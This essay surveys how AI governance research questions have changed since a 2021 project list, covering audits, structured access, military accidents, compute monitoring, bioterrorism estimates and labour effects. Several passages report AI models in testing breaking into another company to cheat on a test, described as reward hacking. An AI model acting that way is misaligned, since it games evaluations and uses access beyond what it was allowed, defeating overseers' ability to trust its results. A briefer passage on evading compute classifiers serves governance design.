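Whether self-governance delays regulation now depends mostly on the US federal government. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls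 are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

The accord brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but without Illinois's penalties. Members of Congress could make its audits a federal requirement, as California did with safety frameworks, or cite the accord as a reason no law is needed. The state laws are evidence against the simple view that voluntary commitments delay regulation, since years of voluntary frameworks did not prevent them. But we can't tell from them how strict the laws would have been if the companies had done nothing.

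### What did the broader impact statements achieve?

Researchers have tried self-governance too. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including possible harm. For 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist, which asked whether the paper discussed negative impacts and let authors answer no. Shevlane wanted someone to interview the organisers of both years to find out why they had introduced the requirement, whether they had weakened it, and whether criticism from researchers had threatened it.

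Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Carlier studied the statements themselves in *AI Ethics Statements*, which appeared in November 2021. The list had come out only five months earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted the work. The four collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 NeurIPS 2020 papers and recorded each paper's subject and its authors' location and type of employer, as Garfinkel describes. They then compared how far different groups engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance on what to write, and open discussion of how it is working.

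Their method can show what researchers wrote, but not whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because an author can write a thoughtful paragraph about harm just before the deadline, long after choosing the project. Nor can it explain the organisers' decisions, which is why Shevlane had proposed interviews. The checklist has lasted longer than the statements did. In 2025 NeurIPS still asked authors whether they had discussed positive and negative impacts. It still accepted "no" as an answer, but rejected papers that left the checklist out.

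### What can controlled access learn from DNA synthesis?

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of handing over the model itself. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's hosting of GPT-3. The developer has to stop people from using the model dangerously, modifying it, or copying it. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, since a customer might order part of a dangerous virus. Some screen their orders, and biologists had proposed selling DNA printers with built-in locks. Shevlane asked why screening wasn't more widespread, how well it worked, and whether DNA orders were easier to check than questions to an AI model.

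Screening DNA orders is probably easier than screening questions to a chatbot, because a screener can compare an order with a database of known dangerous sequences. Questions have no fixed form, and their danger often depends on what the person already knows. But even DNA screening has trouble with unfamiliar sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes using AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Some screening tools missed many of the redesigned versions until their makers updated the tools. Chatbot filters face this problem all the time, since anyone can rephrase a question.

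AI companies have adopted the biologists' approach of checking both customers and requests. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using certain models through its API. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

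Both industries are also vulnerable to suppliers that don't check. If one DNA company refuses an order, the customer can try another, and if a hosted model refuses a request, the user can download an open model. A lock built into a DNA printer may be difficult to remove, but someone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a limit of structured access that the example of DNA synthesis could not have revealed. Structured access protects the public from what users might do with a model, but no user was involved in the July 2026 break-in, when the models were still in testing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI later paused some internal work on another model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. Developers of models with such abilities have to control access inside the company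 before they decide which customers to admit.

### How does AI change military accidents?

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked flawlessly. It had tracked the airliner climbing, yet crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. Ding points to the design of the interface, which put key information on smaller screens and required the crew to call it up in the middle of a crisis.

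Ding used the case to question people's tendency to imagine AI accidents as malfunctions, such as a self-driving car failing in a situation absent from its training. Software can meet every written requirement and still help to cause a disaster, if the requirements ignore how people behave under stress. Only a test that includes the crew could find such a fault. Tested alone, Aegis would have passed, and so would an AI system that gives correct advice in a form that a frightened officer misreads.

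Ding suggested comparing the *Vincennes* with other cases, such as the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The Patriot shootdowns fit the argument less well, because the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles before its operators trusted it. Ding also wanted to know how militaries learn from accidents, and noted that no similar Aegis incident had occurred in the thirty years after the *Vincennes* incident. The Navy may have learned its lesson, but such confrontations are rare enough that luck could also explain the record.

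Ding later returned to the subject in *Machine Failing*, a paper on how flaws in the way militaries acquire and develop software contribute to accidents. This explanation shifts part of the responsibility from the crew to people who made decisions years earlier. If an accident is caused by a screen layout that designers chose long before any sailor used it, retraining the crew won't fix the layout.

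The Hugging Face incident belongs to the other category. Ding allowed that "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, could count as a sophisticated software failure, and models that break into another company to cheat on a test come close to that. A military that uses such models would have to guard against both kinds of accident, which need different remedies. A clearer display helps an officer who is misreading good advice, but it wouldn't stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

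### The smaller questions

Later research touches on several of the remaining ideas, though none of it appears to have come from the list. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), which reviews the analogies people use for AI and their effects on policy, comes closest to the study of memes that Garfinkel requested. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, covers much of what Anderljung wanted from a review of industrial policy, but doesn't focus on national AI champions. Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) considers whether advanced nanotechnology deserves more attention now, whereas Garfinkel had asked about the history of fears about nanotechnology.

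*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023) partly answers Anderljung's question about how easily someone could fool mind-reading technology. Jerry Tang and colleagues recovered the gist of stories from brain scans of people listening to them. Their decoder needed many hours of training on each person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else.

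| Idea | What the list asked | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety in China | Do Chinese planners worry more about false alarms or missed attacks? | No well-known follow-up |
| Nanotechnology fears | Why did people expect catastrophe, and what can AI researchers learn from them? | Snodin, on strategy more than history |
| Bubbles and winters | Does AI investment behave like a financial bubble, and do crashes slow research? | No well-known follow-up |
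| Common memes | Which simple ideas shape how different communities see AI, and which mislead? | Maas, on analogies |
| Strategic trade | How much does a country gain from a national champion? | Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, on industrial policy in general |
| Mind reading | What will be possible, and would it do more good than harm? | Tang and colleagues, on what is possible |

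## How do the questions asked now differ?

In 2024 Anderljung compiled a second, longer list with Moritz von Knebel. They explained that more people wanted to do AI governance research, and that many researchers had more ideas than time. Their introduction, quoted in *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety*, describes the list as an "informal collection of 78 AI governance research ideas". It is the fairest comparison with the 2021 list because the two have the same purpose and Anderljung helped compile both.

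*AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, an online summary of the collection, gives 24 of the questions under eight headings. Some carry on from 2021, such as those on compute thresholds, chip export controls and publication norms. Others respond to what AI companies have done since: why some release their models' weights, how a company should detect and track incidents, and what protection an employee needs to report wrongdoing. A few are as speculative as anything from 2021, including whether governments will nationalise AI and how far AI will speed up the development of new models and chips. None of the headings is for history, which supplied four of the 18 ideas in 2021.

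### Questions for engineers

In 2021 Anderljung asked what kinds of compute monitoring were "technically feasible and cost-effective". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) turned questions like that one into a research field. Anderljung, Garfinkel and Heim were among its 33 authors. The paper defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, which excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer.

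They organise the field as a grid of capacities (what people need to be able to do) and targets (the parts of an AI system they do it to). Four capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) each apply to four targets (data, compute, models and deployment). Verification of data, for example, covers how a developer could prove what a model learned from. Two further capacities, turning laws and policy goals into technical requirements and tracking how AI is changing, apply across all the targets.

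One problem in the pairing of assessment with compute is whether a cloud company can tell what a customer is computing without looking at the customer's code or data. A climate simulation and an AI training run can produce the same bill, but cloud companies also record how busy the processors are. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips working in a regular rhythm for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with how many people are using it. A classifier could learn these patterns, and the company would then report only training runs above a legal threshold.

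A customer trying to evade detection could add pointless computation to disturb the pattern, or split the job between several accounts and providers. The classifier could also misclassify honest customers' work, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding success, so a training run contains a lot of computation that looks like ordinary use. Reuel and colleagues therefore want techniques that withstand both deliberate evasion and changes in hardware, software and algorithms.

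This is much narrower than Anderljung's original question, and a researcher could measure progress on it by a classifier's error rate. It also calls for different expertise. The 2021 contributors wanted people who could read Chinese or knew some biology, while Reuel and colleagues include a table matching problems to cryptographers, hardware engineers and statisticians. They warn that solving every problem in the paper would not solve AI governance, and that a tool for monitoring chips could also help a government spy on legitimate users.

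### Questions from scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) instead derived about 400 questions from four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. For each, they asked what would make it possible, what its main difficulties are, how to reduce those difficulties or switch to a safer course, and how it could end well. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that shifted from technical research towards policy in 2023.

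| Scenario | What happens | A question it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually use them | Which chips would inspectors have to monitor during a halt? |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | How can anyone measure the US lead? |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | How can developers stop rivals from stealing model weights? |
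| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Could security be tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough for rival states to interfere? |

In the first scenario, a halt works only if nobody can train a dangerous model in secret, so governments have to find the chips. Researchers need to know where the largest data centres are and how many chips there are that inspectors could not quickly locate. Better algorithms increase the number of places to watch.

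Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building AI far more capable than people. They favour the halt and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". Unlike Anderljung and Carlier, who did not rank their ideas, they star the most important questions. The starred questions and their sub-questions still make up about 40% of the projects, or roughly 160, which is a lot for a newcomer to choose from. The scenarios make it clear why each question matters, but they also tie the priorities to a premise that many researchers reject. Some of the questions matter even without that premise. For example, how much compute frontier models will need is relevant in all four scenarios.

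### What GovAI works on

GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025. Its annual report describes six main areas of work and identifies the ones GovAI expects to invest in most during 2026.

| Area | A question from 2025 | Focus for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How could outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework? | Complying with new laws in California, New York and the EU; audits |
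| Threat modelling | How much could AI add to the risk of bioterrorism? | Attacks on the power grid, cybercrime, computer worms, chemical weapons |
| US policy | Is it cheaper to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates? | The federal AI Action Plan, workforce policy, competitiveness |
| Economics | How much of a company's work could language models speed up? | Tracking effects on jobs and what helps workers cope |
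| Agents | What systems would link an AI agent's actions to a responsible person? | Not a named priority |
| Regulatory design | What duties should fall on companies that modify someone else's model? | Not a named priority |

Some of these questions have quick, usable answers. Amelia Michael estimated that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would cost a similar amount in the Emirates and in the US. If that is right, American companies are going there for other reasons, such as subsidies or protection against delays at home. Michael treats the estimate as provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates.

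GovAI also planned to take up new subjects in 2026, including how governments and militaries use AI, how society can withstand AI's harms, and what happens when AI automates AI research. Automated AI research could make everything else on the list urgent sooner, because AI that improves AI may leave regulators less time to react. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* is now the first featured publication on Markus Anderljung's GovAI staff profile.

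### A present-day question: AI and bioterrorism

AI companies test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon, but a government can't tell from a test score how much to worry. Luca Righetti tried to use such scores to estimate the risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which GovAI published in December 2025. Righetti built a simple model of attacks by lone individuals, using historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

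Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates the increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Most years would bring no such deaths, but 12,000 a year from a rise of 0.85 percentage points implies an average toll of about 1.4 million per epidemic.

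Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were similar, but every forecast was highly uncertain. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report rather than estimating independently. Fifty years without such an epidemic would not settle which estimate is right either, since the chance of that is about 93% if the annual risk is 0.15% and still about 61% if it is 1.0%.

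The first assumption is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how many novices complete laboratory tasks with and without AI. The model is most useful for showing a company or regulator which measurement would change the estimate, even if the estimate is rough. Righetti also found that safeguards could reduce the risk significantly, and that the risk would be higher if AI helped people discover new viruses.

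### From inequality to exposure

Korinek's 2021 entry on inequality contained three questions. How would a given AI product affect workers once the whole economy had adjusted? How could developers redesign a product that threatened to increase inequality, or should they abandon it? How could governments reform safety nets so that benefits rise automatically when, for instance, workers' share of national income falls?

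GovAI's recent work on the subject starts with measurement. Benjamin Labaschin, Sam Manning and colleagues took existing estimates of what share of each occupation's tasks a language model could substantially speed up, and combined them with data on whom companies employ. If half of a firm's staff have jobs in which 40% of tasks could be sped up this much, and the other half have jobs in which 10% could, the firm's exposure is 25%. The average exposure of American companies was 17% with a language model alone, and 47% if they partly built such models into the software their workers use. In a randomised trial of legal work, Manning and another team found that AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most of the tasks tested.

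These figures address only the first part of Korinek's first question. If demand for a legal task stayed the same, a 34% productivity gain would cut the hours it needs by about a quarter, and a 140% gain by more than half. But cheaper legal work might attract more clients. Whether lawyers end up with less work or lower pay depends on how much additional legal work people buy, which neither the exposure figures nor the trial can show.

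Korinek's other two parts still get some attention. Manning has written about policies for displaced workers, and Klinova, Korinek's co-author, joined Manning and others in a 2025 paper on sharing AI's benefits between countries. The second idea, that developers should change or drop a product because of its effect on inequality, has made the least progress.

### Why the questions changed

The simplest explanation is that researchers now have capable models to study. Garfinkel recalls in GovAI's report that when the centre began, ten years earlier, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys". Nobody could have run the trial of legal work with them. Models have also improved faster than expected. In one 2025 project, GovAI researchers found that language models had already passed biological capability thresholds that experts had expected them to reach only after 2030.

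Interest in compliance reviews and audits comes from governments and the laws they have passed, not from more capable models. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of AI governance research, attributes the field's turning point after 2022 both to binding laws and to reasoning models and autonomous agents. Reasoning models fit the timing less well, since Reuel and colleagues first published in July 2024, before the first well-known one appeared. The review assigns 42% of the research to the European Union and 36% to North America, although most leading AI companies are American. This gives some support to the role of law, since the EU's AI Act may have created work for researchers, but Europe's many universities could also explain the pattern.

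Some questions still matter after the law or order that prompted them is revoked. Reuel and colleagues justified workload classification partly by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order. That order has since been revoked, but regulators who use compute thresholds still need to know which computations count toward them.

The change in GovAI's audience explains more of the difference than any change in its funders. GovAI now describes its purpose as helping "decision-makers", and it reports growing requests for advice from governments and AI companies. It still relies on philanthropy, and its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The older framing survives elsewhere, as in Barnard and Robertson, who address research that is "longtermist focussed".

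Researchers have begun to measure governments as well as models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. It is not presented as a ranking. Relying on public information favours countries that publish their plans, and those countries may not be the ones that would act well in an emergency.

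### What was lost

The case for speculative questions rests on Anderljung's entries about compute, which were written before any AI law used a compute threshold and before the US restricted chip sales to China as a whole. A list limited to the laws and models of 2021 would have missed the subject that later mattered most.

Some of the historical questions have become more relevant too. Zaidi's question about the influence of outside experts now applies to GovAI itself. Anderljung has helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI has sent staff to work temporarily in the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Zaidi's study might have shown how to tell whether any of this work changed a decision.

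No test of a model can answer Ding's question about China. An early warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anderljung and Carlier's list quotes one scholar who thinks Chinese analysts worry more about missed attacks than Americans do, and another who argues that China puts preventing unauthorised use first. Which scholar is right affects how China would set up an AI warning system. GovAI may return to the question in its planned work on military AI.

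Newer researchers still study history. Righetti used past cases, and Barnett and Scher want studies of how governments responded to earlier disasters. Beri (2026) assembled a dataset of past whistleblowers, a subject that is also on the 2024 list. Over 90% of them were insiders, only 13% reported anonymously, and 57–67% suffered retaliation. Known cases leave out people who kept quiet and probably undercount those who stayed anonymous, but the figures still give lawmakers a reason to protect employees whose names are known.

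In all three, researchers use history as evidence on a question they have already chosen. Garfinkel's nanotechnology idea was different, because finding that the earlier fears had been groundless could persuade AI researchers to abandon a question. Analogies can mislead, and Barnett and Scher admit that their proposed halt has no perfect precedent. But a field with estimates as uncertain as Righetti's has good reason to study earlier predictions of disaster, and the newer agendas are weakest in this area.

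### How newcomers find projects

There are now many lists of project ideas, and *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety* collects them, mostly leaving out anything from before 2024. It covers subjects such as testing models, on which one document has more than 100 suggestions from over 20 experts. Lists go out of date quickly. One covered interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and its writer stopped recommending it after two years because it omitted a technique that had since become central.

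The 2024 collection has reached newcomers outside Britain and the US. ILINA, a research programme based in Nairobi, listed it first among the sources of ideas for applicants to its 2025 junior fellowship. ILINA then added its own questions, such as how people and governments in the global south could influence the direction of AI development.

Fellowships offer supervision, whereas the 2021 list came with only a promise to look for it. GovAI's fellows spend three months on a project of their choice with a supervisor, and about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, probably in part because there were three rounds instead of two. The average per round rose by about a quarter, from 4,850 to 6,000.

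GovAI's report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in one place and 81 in another. 81 is probably correct, because GovAI calls its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 an increase of nearly 25%, and an increase from 74 would be 35%. With 81 places, about one application in 222 succeeded. Even if many people applied more than once, most people who want a project in AI governance still have to find one without GovAI's supervision.
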